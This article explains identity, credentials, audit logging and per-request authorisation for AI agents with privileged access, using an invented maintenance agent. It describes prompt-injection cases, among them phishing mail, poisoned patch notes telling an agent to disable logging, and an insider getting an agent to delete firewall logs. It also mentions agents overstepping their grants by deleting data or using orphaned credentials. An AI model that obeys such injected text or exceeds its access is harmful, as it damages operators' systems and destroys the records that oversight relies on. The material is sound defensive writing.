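# Identity and audit logging requirements for autonomous AI agents with privileged access

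## AI agents, privileged access and the kinds of rule that apply

An AI agent is software in which an AI model, usually a large language model, chooses and carries out actions through tools with little or no human intervention. The tools are ordinary programs such as a command line, a database client or a payments interface. Organisations now give agents rights that used to belong to system administrators, payment clerks and the accounts under which background software runs. In response, security bodies have said that each agent should have its own identity and that a system should check its permissions as it acts. They have also said that its actions should go into a log it cannot alter, and that a person or body should answer for them. All of these demands appear in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which six cyber agencies from Australia, Canada,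 New Zealand, the UK and the US published on 1 May 2026 (hereafter "the joint guidance").

### How an agent comes to hold privileged access

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a cycle in which an agent takes in instructions, fetches context from other resources, processes the results, perhaps takes an action, and returns a response. The agent may repeat this cycle many times before it finishes. The model produces only text, which the software around it turns into a command or a call to another system. This software normally holds the credential, which is whatever a principal presents to prove its identity or rights, such as a key, certificate or token. A principal is any person, program or agent that a system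 can recognise and grant rights to. The operator, the organisation that runs the agent and grants it access, can set a goal as loose as "minimise downtime for this server", an example from the joint guidance, and leave the steps to the model.

Access is privileged when it goes beyond an ordinary user's and extends to changing systems, accounts, permissions, payments or logs. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Privileged user accounts* defines privileged users by their capabilities, listing the power to modify system configurations, account privileges, event logs and the security settings of applications. It also includes users with limited rights who can still bypass some of a system's controls. NIST's glossary emphasises trust, defining a *privileged user* as someone the organisation has authorised, and therefore trusts, to perform security-relevant functions that ordinary users may not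 perform.

The Australian wording suits agents better, because an agent may be able to do much more than anyone meant to trust it to do. The wording also mentions event logs, which matters because an administrator's account can often edit the record of its own actions.

Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *AC-2(7) Privileged User Accounts*, a university's version of a NIST control, lists managing cryptographic keys and accounts, and administering databases, networks and websites, as privileged work. Truyo's *AC.L2-3.1.7*, which reproduces NIST text on protecting sensitive government information, adds patching, the routine installation of software fixes. Patching is repetitive, so it is an obvious candidate for an agent, but it requires the right to replace the software on a machine.

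### Four functions that depend on one another

Security engineers distinguish between identification, authentication, authorisation and auditing. Identification attaches a name to a principal. Authentication tests whether whoever claims that name is entitled to it, usually by checking a credential. Authorisation determines whether the principal may take the action it is attempting. Auditing means recording who did what, when, to what and with what result, and examining that record afterwards.

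Booth and colleagues ask industry separate questions under each heading, which shows how much is still open. Under identification, they ask whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only as long as a task. Under authentication, they ask how operators should issue, update and revoke an agent's keys. Their questions on auditing include how to tie an agent's actions to the human who authorised them.

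The order matters because each function relies on the ones before it. A permission attached to a name protects very little if anyone can claim the name, and a weakness in any earlier function makes the audit log less reliable. The log can identify an actor only if that actor had its own identity when it acted. Suppose two engineers and three agents share one administrator key. Every login succeeds, every permission check returns the correct answer for that account, and the log correctly records that "admin" deleted a table at 02:14. An investigator might use network addresses or working hours to narrow down who did it, but the log entry fits all five equally well.

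This is a common way of running agents. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, says that the practice of giving agents personal and workplace credentials has spread quickly and breaks the link between a transaction and whoever carried it out. Installing an agent on an employee's own machine, under the employee's own account, has the same effect. Static API keys (long-lived strings that one program presents to another) are weaker still, since anyone who holds the key can make the call and the key doesn't prove who they are.

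Audit logging also depends on the authorisation rules. If those rules let an agent write to the log, the log is poor evidence about that agent, however well the operator has named and authenticated the agent.

### Why service-account practice fits agents badly

Software has held privileged access for decades through service accounts, which are accounts used by software rather than by a person. For a typical nightly backup job, an engineer can read the script, grant rights to the folders it touches and leave the arrangement alone for years. The log entry "backup-service" is informative because only one program uses the account and its code shows what it does. Security teams have never much liked the standing passwords and broad rights that tend to build up around such accounts, but fixed permissions are reasonable for software whose behaviour is fixed.

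An AI agent chooses its own steps, so an engineer who reads its code before deployment learns what it can access but not much about what it will do. NIST warns that agents working from broad instructions may try several routes to a goal, use tools or data that nobody expected, and in bad cases delete whole datasets or codebases. Even under strict limits, an agent may exploit a vulnerability or pick up an orphaned credential that an earlier user or program left behind.

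An attacker can also redirect an agent through prompt injection, which means placing text in the agent's input that makes it follow the attacker's instructions. The joint guidance describes an agent that monitors email and downloads malware because it follows instructions in a phishing message. The attacker can reach the agent indirectly by putting instructions in a web page that it retrieves during a search. Conventional programs are vulnerable to injection attacks too, but the flaw is usually in identifiable code that a programmer can fix. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is processing as one stream of text, and there is no reliable fix for that.

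Some agents, unlike service accounts, can create sub-agents to handle parts of a task, and those sub-agents may delegate further. One account then no longer corresponds to one program, and the operator may not see how long the chain of delegation has become. If the sub-agents all use their parent's credential, the log records them as a single actor.

Finally, an agent may act differently on identical input. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners attribute this to randomness in the model, differences in the text in its context, and changes in its environment. When a script misbehaves, an engineer can often reproduce the fault by running it again on the same data, so a log with little detail is tolerable. Rerunning an agent may produce a different sequence of actions, so investigators have to rely on the log for much of what they could previously learn from the code.

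NIST treats most of the problems as old identity-management failings on a larger scale, and argues that existing standards are the right foundation. That seems correct for shared passwords and permanent keys, which were bad practice long before agents, but less convincing for unpredictable behaviour. The joint guidance also places agents within established security frameworks, but acknowledges that controls designed for human staff do not always carry over to them. Agents fall between the existing models for staff and for software because they have something like an employee's discretion but run at software speed on a software credential.

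### Least privilege when the steps are unknown

Least privilege means granting only the rights a task needs, for only as long as it needs them. The principle already applies to software. Control AC-6 in Special Publication 800-53, NIST's main catalogue of security controls, covers users "or processes acting on behalf of users" (STIG Viewer, *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*). Under the accompanying discussion, processes should run with no more privilege than their purpose requires. An agent is such a process, so an organisation that follows the catalogue does not need a new rule to apply least privilege to agents.

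One scenario in the joint guidance shows how the principle prevents misuse. An organisation gives an update agent broad write access across the file system so that it can install patches. A malicious insider then asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both, even though the insider does not belong to the privileged IT group. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program with high privileges that someone who lacks them induces to use them. Installing patches does not require the right to delete firewall logs. If the operator had limited the agent to the files that patching changes, it could not have deleted the logs, however the prompt was worded.

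Deciding which rights to grant is harder for an agent than for a script. An engineer can derive a script's rights from its code, but must work out an agent's from the task alone. Booth and colleagues list as an open question how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict the actions required. With a narrow grant, the agent will sometimes have to stop partway through legitimate work and ask a human for more access. If it asks too often, people begin to click "allow" without reading, a habit that NIST calls consent fatigue. A broad grant avoids the interruptions but leaves the firewall logs exposed.

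The agencies recommend limiting each grant to specific resources, specific operations on them, and a set period, with credentials that expire when the job ends. The time limit helps even if the operator has chosen the wrong resources or operations, because it limits how long the agent can use them. These measures are only a partial answer, because permissions restrict only what an agent can reach, and an agent with a legitimate right to restart servers can still restart the wrong one.

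### Which rules bind, and whom

Identity and logging rules differ greatly in how binding they are, even though the texts look similar. Statutes and regulations bind everyone within their scope. The US HIPAA Security Rule, for example, obliges hospitals and health insurers to give each user a unique identifier and to record activity in systems that hold electronic health data. Contractual standards bind those who agree to them, as a shop that takes card payments accepts the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard through its agreement with its bank. A control catalogue, which is a long list of security measures to choose from, becomes binding when another rule adopts it. The U.S. Department of Education's *Information Technology (IT) Access Control (AC) Standard* (2025), for example, turned controls from SP 800-53 into the department's own access rules. Voluntary guidance is advice, such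 as the joint guidance, which carries a disclaimer that its contents are general and no substitute for legal advice.

In this field, "requirement" often means a recommendation, and the grammar of a rule does not show which it is. The joint guidance's instruction to deny access to any agent or key missing from the operator's registry is phrased as an order, but it appears under the heading "Recommended best practices". AC-6 is also phrased as an order. It is binding on federal departments, but private firms can ignore it unless a contract or regulator requires them to follow it. Whether a rule is a requirement depends on who has to comply and what happens if they do not.

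Guidance written specifically for agents is mostly voluntary. Most of the binding rules are older and cover users, accounts and processes in general, so they apply to an agent only to the extent that it counts as one of those. Voluntary guidance can become binding if a regulator adopts it or a customer writes it into a contract. NIST's work on agent identity is still some way from that point. *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page of the NIST centre that published the concept paper (NCCoE), still invites comments, and the centre's planned practice guide would be voluntary.

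The "SI" in that title stands for "super intelligence", which US agencies are adopting in place of "artificial intelligence" under Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026, cited on NIST's *Super intelligence* page. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order gives the new term the meaning that federal law already gives to AI. An "SI agent" in a document from autumn 2026 is therefore the same thing as an AI agent in an earlier one. The term is unrelated to the technology industry's "superintelligence", a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability. Old rules, contracts and grants are exempt, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, so both terms will remain in use. The NCCoE page itself links to a concept paper with "AI" in its title.

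### A maintenance agent

The technical discussion from here on uses one invented example. A company runs a maintenance agent that keeps its servers up to date. One evening Dana, one of the company's administrators, starts the agent and tells it to install the latest security patches on a group of servers. The agent inspects each machine, reads the supplier's notes on each patch, decides on an order of work and installs the software. Some patches take effect only after a restart. Dana has already gone home when the agent creates a sub-agent to restart the servers and gives it the list of machines.

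## Giving each agent its own identity and credentials

The maintenance agent's sub-agent has instructions to restart a list of servers. When it connects to the first one, the company's systems must be able to distinguish it from the agent that created it, from Dana, and from an intruder on the same network. The joint guidance therefore recommends that developers build every agent as a distinct principal with its own keys or certificates.

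Such an identity relies on a linked pair of keys, one private and one public. The agent's software keeps the private key secret and signs data with it. Anyone who has the public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. A certificate is a statement, signed by an issuing authority, that a public key belongs to a particular name. It lets a server that trusts the authority recognise an agent that has never connected to it before.

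### What the identity attaches to

The operator has to decide what the name in the certificate refers to, which is less obvious for an agent than for a person. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that the question came up during a discussion of OAuth client identifiers at the San Francisco meeting of the IETF, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. OAuth is a standard that lets a program obtain limited access to a service by presenting a token. Flanagan says that people in the field have not always been precise about whether a client identifier refers to a piece of software or one running copy of it. With agents, the name could also refer to the underlying model or the task.

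| The identity attaches to | An investigator can establish | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Whether incidents at different operators involve the same model | Whose agent acted, and on what job |
| The software version | Which code, instructions and tools the agent had | Which of several running copies acted |
| The running instance | Which process acted, on which machine | Which job it was doing, if it had several |
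| The task | Which actions belong to one job | Which program acted, if several shared the job |

Suppose one of the servers restarts twice during the night and the second restart corrupts a database. An identity for the model would be almost useless, because thousands of unrelated agents may run on the same model. A version identity would show whether the agent was working from outdated instructions. If two copies of the agent were running, only instance identities would show that each had restarted the server once. A task identity would connect both restarts to Dana's request if the operator had recorded who started the task.

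The most practical arrangement is probably for the operator to give each agent's role a lasting name and log the version, instance and task beside it, because people can review a list of forty roles but could hardly review a list of every instance that ran for three minutes.

Outside services usually need much less information. A patch supplier may have to confirm that the maintenance agent belongs to a paying customer, but it doesn't need Dana's name or a list of machines without the patch. Flanagan points out that a service can establish an agent's authority without learning who granted it, and worries about identifiers that let different services link one person's activities, as trackers already do with web browsing. The operator can avoid much of this linking by keeping the detailed identifiers in its own logs.

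### From registration to removal

An agent's identity should begin with an entry in the agent registry, the operator's list of approved agents. The joint guidance recommends a registry but leaves its contents largely open. ABT Labs, a little-known research group, proposes a fairly complete entry: a unique identifier, a named owner, an accountable executive, a risk tier, the systems and types of action the agent may use, and a status of active, suspended or decommissioned. Under its proposal, an agent without an entry gets no credentials.

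The owner is the field operators are most likely to neglect. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, wants operators to record the owner's name when they create an agent, because if they look for a responsible person only after an incident, they may not find one. Kalyanasundaram's *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents* also argues for tying each identity to an accountable owner throughout its life. The maintenance agent's owner should be whoever runs the server team, rather than Dana, who only started it that evening. Another administrator may start it tomorrow. The operator also needs a rule for what happens when an owner leaves the company, since the agent will keep running.

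The registry then binds the identity to a role. The maintenance agent's role lets it install patches, and the sub-agent's role lets it restart machines. Because the roles are separate, the sub-agent cannot install software even if someone redirects it.

It is best to generate an agent's private key on the machine where the agent will use it, or in a security chip there, so that nobody has to send it anywhere. Spruce Systems (2026), an identity software company, wants the organisation that owns the agent to manage keys centrally, using cryptographic modules validated under the US government's FIPS 140 standard. It also suggests adapting for agents the levels that NIST uses to grade how strongly people authenticate. A maintenance agent with administrator rights would then need stronger authentication than an agent that books meeting rooms.

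Rotation means replacing a key or certificate before it expires. The agent's name stays the same, so its log entries from before and after the change remain linked. The old and new credentials usually both work for a while. Administrators who have to rotate credentials by hand tend to put it off, because a mistake can cut off a running service. This is one of the main reasons keys meant to last three months stay in use for years.

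In an emergency, an operator can suspend an agent to stop it immediately while keeping its record and configuration for investigators. To enforce the suspension, the issuing authority must stop renewing the agent's certificate, and the systems the agent uses must reject the one it already has. Changing the agent's registry entry from "active" to "suspended" does neither by itself. If the systems check only the expiry date, a suspended agent with a one-hour certificate may keep working for up to an hour.

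The joint guidance recommends that systems deny access to any agent or key missing from the registry. Checking the name alone would let in an intruder who had created a new key for "maintenance-agent". The rule also makes every privileged action depend on the registry. If the registry goes offline during an urgent patch, the operator must either let the work stop or rely on a recent copy, which may still list an agent suspended ten minutes earlier.

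The agencies also recommend periodically comparing the registry with the agents that are running. A running agent with no entry suggests that somebody deployed it without approval. An entry with no running agent may mean that a project ended but left behind credentials that someone else could use. A monthly comparison would miss most sub-agents because they exist only briefly. For those, it makes more sense to compare the registry with the issuing authority's record of every certificate it has signed. Agents on employees' own computers are even harder to find, and NIST warns that local deployment makes it difficult to keep a central repository of identities.

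When the operator removes an agent, it should revoke the agent's keys and delete its permissions but keep its registry entry, and it should never give the old name to a new agent. Log entries may remain for years after the agent is gone, and an investigator who looks up "maintenance-agent-3" should not find an unrelated program with the same name.

### Issuing a short-lived certificate with SPIFFE

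SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open specification for giving running programs their own identities. Its reference implementation, SPIRE, consists of a central server, which signs certificates, and a local service on each machine. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* calls the local service the "SPIRE Agent", but it is a conventional program with no AI in it.

For the maintenance agent, the process runs as follows.

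1. An engineer creates a registration entry on the SPIRE server. It contains the name "ops/maintenance-agent" and the conditions that a program must meet to receive it. Here the program must run on the company's operations machine, under the account "maint", from a file with a particular hash. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes.

2. When the operations machine starts up, its local SPIRE service sends the server evidence of which machine it is. Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor, lists the forms this can take, including an identifier from the cloud provider and a signature from a TPM, a chip that stores keys. If the evidence is sound, the server trusts the local service to hand out identities on that machine.

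3. The local service finds out which identities belong on the machine, requests certificates for them and keeps these in memory.

4. Dana starts the agent. Its software connects to the local service through a channel open only to programs on the same machine, and asks for a certificate. Evertrust, a certificate vendor, gives the name of this request as FetchX509SVID. The agent sends no password or key with it.

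5. The local service asks the operating system about the process that made the request. It compares the account and the file's hash with the conditions in the registration entry.

6. If they match, the agent's software receives a certificate, the private key that goes with it, and a set of authority certificates for checking the identity of other programs. The engineer has set the certificate to last for one hour.

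7. Before the hour is up, the local service obtains a replacement and passes it to the agent's software, which doesn't need to restart.

The main advantage of SPIRE is that the fourth step uses no password. Most ways of handing out credentials require the program to already have a secret, which an engineer has to store somewhere and an attacker can look for. SPIRE replaces that secret with facts about the machine and the process.

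The agent can now connect to the servers with mutual TLS, as the joint guidance recommends for all calls between agents and from agents to services. TLS protects ordinary web traffic, where normally only the website presents a certificate. In mutual TLS, both sides present one, and each signs part of the opening exchange to prove that it holds the matching private key. The server can then verify that the caller is "ops/maintenance-agent", and the agent can verify that it has reached the right server. The agencies give the purpose as non-repudiation, which is a stronger requirement than authentication.

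The conditions in the registration entry determine which programs can obtain the agent's identity. The maintenance agent's shell commands run under the same account as the agent, "maint". If the engineer had required only that account, a malicious script that the agent downloaded and executed could request a certificate from the local service and receive the agent's identity. Requiring the program file's hash prevents this, because the script is a different file.

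SPIRE also identifies processes, and a sub-agent is not always a separate process. Many agent frameworks create a sub-agent by starting another conversation with the model inside the same program. The parent and sub-agent then share one process, so SPIRE issues them a single identity, and the servers cannot distinguish a restart command sent by the parent from one sent by the sub-agent. If the company wants separate names in its logs, it has to run the sub-agent as a separate program with its own registration entry.

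The certificate authenticates the agent but contains no information about Dana's instructions. Token exchange and per-request permission checks determine whether Dana could authorise a restart.

### What attestation shows

Both of SPIRE's checks are forms of attestation, which means producing evidence about a machine or the software on it. The CNCF's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* describes them as verifying the infrastructure and the process. The joint guidance sets a demanding standard, recommending that agents prove cryptographically that they are running the expected, unmodified code.

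Checking a file's hash through the operating system meets that standard only if the operating system has not been compromised, because an attacker who controls it can supply whatever hash the local service will accept. Hardware attestation is stronger. As the machine starts, each layer of software records a hash of the next layer in the TPM before running it. The TPM signs this record with a key that never leaves the chip, and a remote server can compare the record with the expected values. An attacker who has replaced the operating system cannot easily hide the change, because the previous layer recorded the replacement's hash before running it.

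Even good hardware attestation usually describes the software at the moment it was loaded. The joint guidance notes that agents and tools may load new packages while they run, and an earlier measurement won't include those. Every legitimate update also changes the agent's hash, so the agent will lose access unless the operator approves the new hash before releasing the update. Teams that release several times a day will be tempted to loosen the check.

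Attestation provides far less evidence about how a model will behave. Suppose an attacker plants an instruction in a supplier's patch notes telling any agent that reads them to turn off logging before installing the patch. The maintenance agent reads the notes and complies. The attacker has changed only the agent's input, so its code is unmodified, its certificate is valid, the hash matches, and every check on its identity succeeds.

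An operator can also attest the model by hashing the file of numerical weights that determines its responses. This would detect a substituted or tampered model, but the weights are too complex for anyone to predict from them what the model will do with a given set of patch notes. Many operators can't hash the weights because the model they use runs on another company's computers. They can attest the software around the model, but must rely on the provider for assurance that the model is the one they tested.

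Attestation is still useful for agents because it lets an investigator rule out altered code and concentrate on the inputs, the permissions and the model, which provide most of the explanation for an agent's actions.

### API keys, tokens and proof of possession

A static API key is much simpler. An engineer generates a long string on a supplier's website and pastes it into the agent's configuration file. The agent's software sends the string with every request, and the supplier looks it up in a table. Setup takes five minutes, which largely explains why static keys are popular.

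An agent that uses an API key sends the key with every request, so the key can leak from request logs as well as from the configuration file. Agents increase this risk because they read files and write text as part of their work. If the key is in a file that the agent can open, an attacker can use prompt injection to make the agent copy it into an email or a support ticket. With a certificate, the private key never crosses the network, and well-designed software keeps it out of the model's input.

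Some services don't accept certificates from their customers' programs. Many issue OAuth tokens instead, which normally expire and can limit what the holder may do. Most of these tokens are bearer tokens, which IDPro, an association of identity professionals, defines as usable by anyone who possesses them. A thief who copies one has the same access as the agent until the token expires.

The IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* removes that weakness by binding the token to a key, so that only a sender that holds the private key can use it. The maintenance agent's software first creates a key pair. When it requests a token from the supplier, it signs the request, and the supplier puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token. The software must then attach a signed statement, called a proof, to every request. The proof contains the address and type of the request,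 the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. The supplier checks that the signature is valid, that the key matches the fingerprint and that the proof is recent. It can also reject a proof it has seen before.

If a debugging log captures one of the agent's requests in full, including the token and proof, a thief who reads the log the next morning can't use the token, even if it is valid for another month. The captured proof covers only that one request and is out of date, and creating a new one requires the private key, which the software never sent.

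DPoP's protection disappears if the thief also obtains the key, so software gains very little from it when the key and token are stored in the same unprotected file. NHI Mgmt Group, which covers the security of non-human identities, observes that DPoP turns token theft into a problem of guarding keys and validating proofs. An intruder inside the agent's process may not need to copy the key, since it can get the software to sign new proofs. The proof also leaves out the body of the request, so the encrypted connection has to ensure that the instructions inside arrive unchanged.

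### How long a stolen credential stays useful

Short credential lifetimes limit the damage when these defences fail. If a thief copies a credential at a random moment in its life and nobody notices, the thief can use it for half its lifetime on average. That is 45 days for an API key that lasts 90 days and 30 minutes for a private key whose certificate lasts one hour, a ratio of 2,160 to 1.

Suppose the company discovers a theft after ten days and cancels the credential at once. In eight cases out of nine, the API key had more than ten days left when the thief took it, so the thief can use it for the full ten days. In the ninth case, the key expires before the company discovers the theft, after five days on average. The mean exposure is therefore (8/9 × 10) + (1/9 × 5), or about 9.4 days.

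| | 90-day API key | One-hour certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Longest possible exposure | 90 days | 1 hour |
| Average, if nobody notices | 45 days | 30 minutes |
| Average, if the company cancels it after 10 days | 9.4 days | 30 minutes |

Many API keys never expire, so a stolen key stays usable until someone notices the theft. Quick detection therefore helps a great deal with API keys, but it makes no difference with a short-lived certificate, which expires long before anyone reacts.

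These figures make the certificate look slightly better than it is, because SPIRE normally renews about halfway through a certificate's life, so the one in use has between 30 and 60 minutes left, or 45 on average. More seriously, an intruder who remains on the machine can collect each new certificate as it arrives, so short lifetimes mainly protect against someone who copies a credential and leaves. Half an hour is also plenty of time for a prepared attacker to delete a database.

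Short-lived credentials also make the issuing system critical. A 90-day key needs replacing about four times a year, while a certificate renewed every half hour needs 17,520 replacements. If the SPIRE server goes down for more than an hour, every agent that depends on it loses its credentials, including the maintenance agent that might have helped repair it. That risk seems reasonable for privileged access, but operators should plan for such outages before they shorten credential lifetimes.

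### NIST's case against shared and long-lived credentials

The joint guidance warns that attackers can steal agents' keys and tokens when organisations leave them unchanged, share them between agents or protect them badly. In its blog post of 27 August 2026, NIST argues that shared credentials also lead to a loss of accountability. It considers this most serious in finance and health care, where parties must be able to prove who carried out a transaction.

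NIST wants each agent to have a unique identifier and its own credentials and permissions, bound to the person or system that operates it. Without that binding, a company could give every agent a separate key and still be unable to tell whom any of them was working for.

NIST argues against long-lived credentials because operators leave API keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files, logs and the plain-text notes that many agents use for instructions. The more tools and networks an agent uses, the more places its key can leak. NIST also notes that operators create short-lived agents but give them credentials that last much longer. In the maintenance example, the sub-agent might finish in twenty minutes and leave behind a key that works until spring.

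Credential sharing can also return to a well-designed system. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, has a feature called elicitation for requesting more information from the user partway through a task. NIST warns that an agent could use it to ask for a password and then act as that user. The protocol advises against using elicitation for sensitive information, but an administrator may well type the password anyway.

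NIST recommends short-lived, narrowly limited credentials that work only with the intended service, and says the technology for them already exists. Its more detailed advice on tokens began as a draft by Galluzzo and Regenscheid, *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, addressed to government agencies and cloud providers. NIST (2026) announced the final guidelines on 15 September. A sequel to the August post, on the principles behind durable agent identity, appeared on 27 October as *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, by Booth and three colleagues (2026).

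Practice lags well behind the advice. The OpenID Foundation (2026), a standards body for online login, describes a mismatch between the fine-grained results that people expect from identity systems and what organisations have put in place. In August 2026, the US intelligence official Doug Cossa said that the government had no unified system across its agencies for establishing an agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). There is considerable interest, however. NIST's concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026).

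Convenience probably explains the gap better than ignorance does. A reader from Atsign, a company that sells an alternative, commented under NIST's post that each of these bad patterns was once the fastest way to get an agent working, and that guidance alone would not change that. NIST similarly expects consumers to keep sharing passwords with agents until the secure method is also the easy one. Consumer services do not control the agents that visit them, and if a customer has shared a password, the service may be unable to tell the agent from the customer. The FIDO Alliance, which develops alternatives to passwords, is looking at agent credentials tied to a user's identity, but NIST describes that work as early-stage.

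### Whether existing standards can be extended

NIST wants agents to build on existing standards, including SPIFFE and OAuth. It also points to newer work that extends them, such as the IETF's WIMSE project on identifying programs that operate across several computing environments. The case for this approach is largely practical, since engineers have spent years finding the faults in these standards and cloud providers already support them. Engineers would have to find the faults in a new system while agents were already restarting servers and making payments.

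Some critics doubt that identity systems designed for people and predictable software can be extended to agents. Artis, writing for the Cloud Security Alliance, argues that organisations should design credentials around how agents work, as short-lived programs that behave unpredictably and whose permissions are decided while they run. Artis says they should do this now, before they have built too much on unsuitable systems. Even so, Artis's design aligns with the WIMSE work that NIST also recommends.

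Permissions limit only what an agent can reach, as the poisoned patch notes show. Another reader of NIST's post objected that identity management therefore can't simply be extended to agents, but any new identity system would have the same limitation. A better name or a stronger key would not have stopped the maintenance agent from following the attacker's instructions. The remedy has to be limits on the agent's actions, along with monitoring.

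The criticism is more persuasive when agents cross organisational boundaries. A reader from Hushmesh, another company with a rival design, argued that an agent inherits all the weaknesses of the organisation that runs it, including those of its administrators and key management. An outside company that accepts the agent's certificate has to trust all of that without being able to inspect it. If the agent calls another organisation's agent, which calls a third, each organisation adds more that has to be taken on trust. Hushmesh wants identifiers that are cryptographically linked to the people, organisations and software behind an agent, so that others can verify these links themselves.

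SPIFFE lets organisations recognise each other's programs by exchanging the authority certificates that each uses to check identities. This is manageable among a few partners, but if every organisation needs an agreement with every other, ten organisations need 45 agreements and a hundred need 4,950.

Decentralised identifiers are one proposed alternative. The holder creates the identifier and a key pair, then publishes the public key in a document that others can look up. No central authority has to issue the identifier, so two companies with no prior relationship can still check each other's signatures. The joint guidance lists decentralised identifiers as one option alongside ordinary certificates and cloud providers' identity services.

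Decentralised identifiers solve a narrower problem than their supporters sometimes suggest. Anyone can create one, including a criminal. A valid signature shows that the same party still controls the key, but not that the party is a reputable software supplier or that its agent has permission to restart a system. Someone the other side already trusts still has to vouch for both, which brings back many of the institutions the design was meant to avoid.

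The IETF's *Agent Identity Registry* (2026), an early proposal and not an adopted standard, would create a registration system specifically for agents. Competing registrars would enrol them through procedures designed for software, without the browser pages and puzzles meant for people. Agents with keys in secure hardware would receive the highest level of trust, while those that exist only as software could join at a lower one. The design aims to prevent one failed or dishonest organisation from bringing down the whole system. Someone would still have to decide which registrars to trust, and competition could favour those with the weakest checks.

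NIST's argument is stronger for agents that stay within one company. The company controls both ends of every connection and can give the maintenance agent its own short-lived certificate with existing software. The standards are much less complete for connections between companies that have no existing relationship, and new designs may well be useful there. Even then, Flanagan suspects that deciding when to use the new mechanisms and how much information they should carry will be at least as hard as inventing them.

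## Checking permission at each action and along chains of delegation

A certificate lets a server identify the agent calling it. The server must still determine whether that agent may take a specific action, such as restarting a particular machine at a particular time, and on whose behalf it is acting. The operator's systems can decide this once, when the agent starts, or again at every action.

### How a start-up check goes stale

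A single permission check at start-up can go out of date while the maintenance agent is still running, although it is quick and was good enough for a backup job that did the same thing every night. Suppose the check runs only when Dana starts the agent at 18:00. The company's systems look up the agent's role, find that it may patch and restart a group of servers, and store that answer until the agent finishes. By 22:00 the database team may have taken a server off the list, or the security team may have suspended the agent, but the stored answer is still "allow".

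The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers can exploit stale decisions of this kind. In their example, an organisation adds another company's scheduling component to an agent that sorts customer support tickets. It doesn't properly review the component's privileges, and it grants broad access at start-up. When an attacker compromises the component, the agent keeps relying on its cached decisions, so the attacker can call sensitive account-management functions through it. The attacker then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

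The agencies recommend verifying identity and authorisation for each request at a central policy decision point, the component that decides whether to allow it. Repeating the check achieves little if the decision point only looks up whether the support agent has the right to manage accounts, because the result will be the same each time. The check must include something that can change between requests, such as which customer's ticket the agent is working on.

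### What happens to a single request

The joint guidance does not specify what a decision point should consider or return. Common designs pair it with an enforcement point, which sits in front of the resource and carries out the decision. Suppose the sub-agent tries to restart the server web-03 at 22:10.

1. The model produces a restart command. The software around it sends the command to the server's management service, along with a token and proof that it holds the matching key.

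2. The enforcement point, which is part of the management service, checks the token's signature and expiry time and holds the command back.

3. It sends the decision point a description of the request: which agent is acting, for whom, what it wants to do, to which machine, and under which task.

4. The decision point compares the description with the company's policy and with current facts from other systems.

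5. It returns "allow" or "deny". Some designs can also return a condition, such as a time limit or the need for a human's approval.

6. The enforcement point releases the command or rejects it, and logs the decision.

The table shows how two requests from the same sub-agent, fifteen minutes apart, can have different results.

| Condition | Source of the fact | web-03 at 22:10 | db-02 at 22:25 |
|---|---|---|---|
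| The agent is active | Agent registry | Yes | Yes |
| The token covers this action on this machine | Token | Yes | Yes |
| The maintenance window is open | Change calendar | Yes | Yes |
| No backup is running | Monitoring system | Yes | No |
| Decision | | Allow | Deny |

Nobody could have known at 18:00 that a backup of db-02 would still be running at 22:25. The facts must also come from systems that the agent cannot write to. If the agent adds "Dana has approved this" to its request, the decision point has no independent evidence of the approval, and an attacker may be controlling the agent.

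Checking every request takes some time. If the evening's work involves 3,000 requests and each check takes five milliseconds, the checks add 15 seconds, which hardly matters for patching. An operator with a busier agent may cache decisions for five minutes, but then a withdrawn permission can keep working for up to that long. If the decision point fails, the enforcement point must either block everything or allow everything. The agencies generally advise that agents should, by default, stop and refer uncertain cases to a human.

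Many applications can connect to one decision point more easily if they all use the same interface. AuthZEN, an OpenID Foundation specification, standardises that interface, and NIST points to it as a way to apply detailed permissions on a larger scale.

Checking permission afresh at each action can still miss the overall effect of an agent's work. One reader of NIST's post on agent identity observed that each authorisation may be valid while the work as a whole drifts from what somebody originally approved. Suppose four database servers hold copies of the same data. Restarting one is harmless, but a decision point that evaluates each request separately will allow all four to restart at once, taking the database offline. To prevent this, the decision point must count the restarts already in progress, so it needs a history of actions as well as a list of rights.

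### Just-in-time rights and the ban on self-promotion

Just-in-time access gives an agent its most dangerous rights only while it uses them. For most of the evening, the maintenance agent can only inspect machines. When a server is ready, the agent's software requests the right to restart it, receives a credential that lasts ten minutes, and loses the right when the restart finishes. The joint guidance recommends such credentials for high-impact or privileged actions, and a fresh cryptographic proof of identity before every privileged call.

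If the agent restarts four servers a month, one after another, its right to restart them exists for 40 minutes, compared with 43,200 minutes for a standing right in a 30-day month. An intruder who copied the agent's credentials at a random moment would have about a 1 in 1,080 chance of finding a usable restart right.

An intruder who can steer the agent is much more likely to succeed, because the agent can request the right itself. The protection from just-in-time access therefore depends on the condition for granting it. If the system grants every well-formed request, it adds only a delay and a log entry. Requiring an approved change record that the agent cannot create makes the intruder's task harder. NIST observes that just-in-time access is still far from universal, even though organisations increasingly adopt the wider security approach it belongs to.

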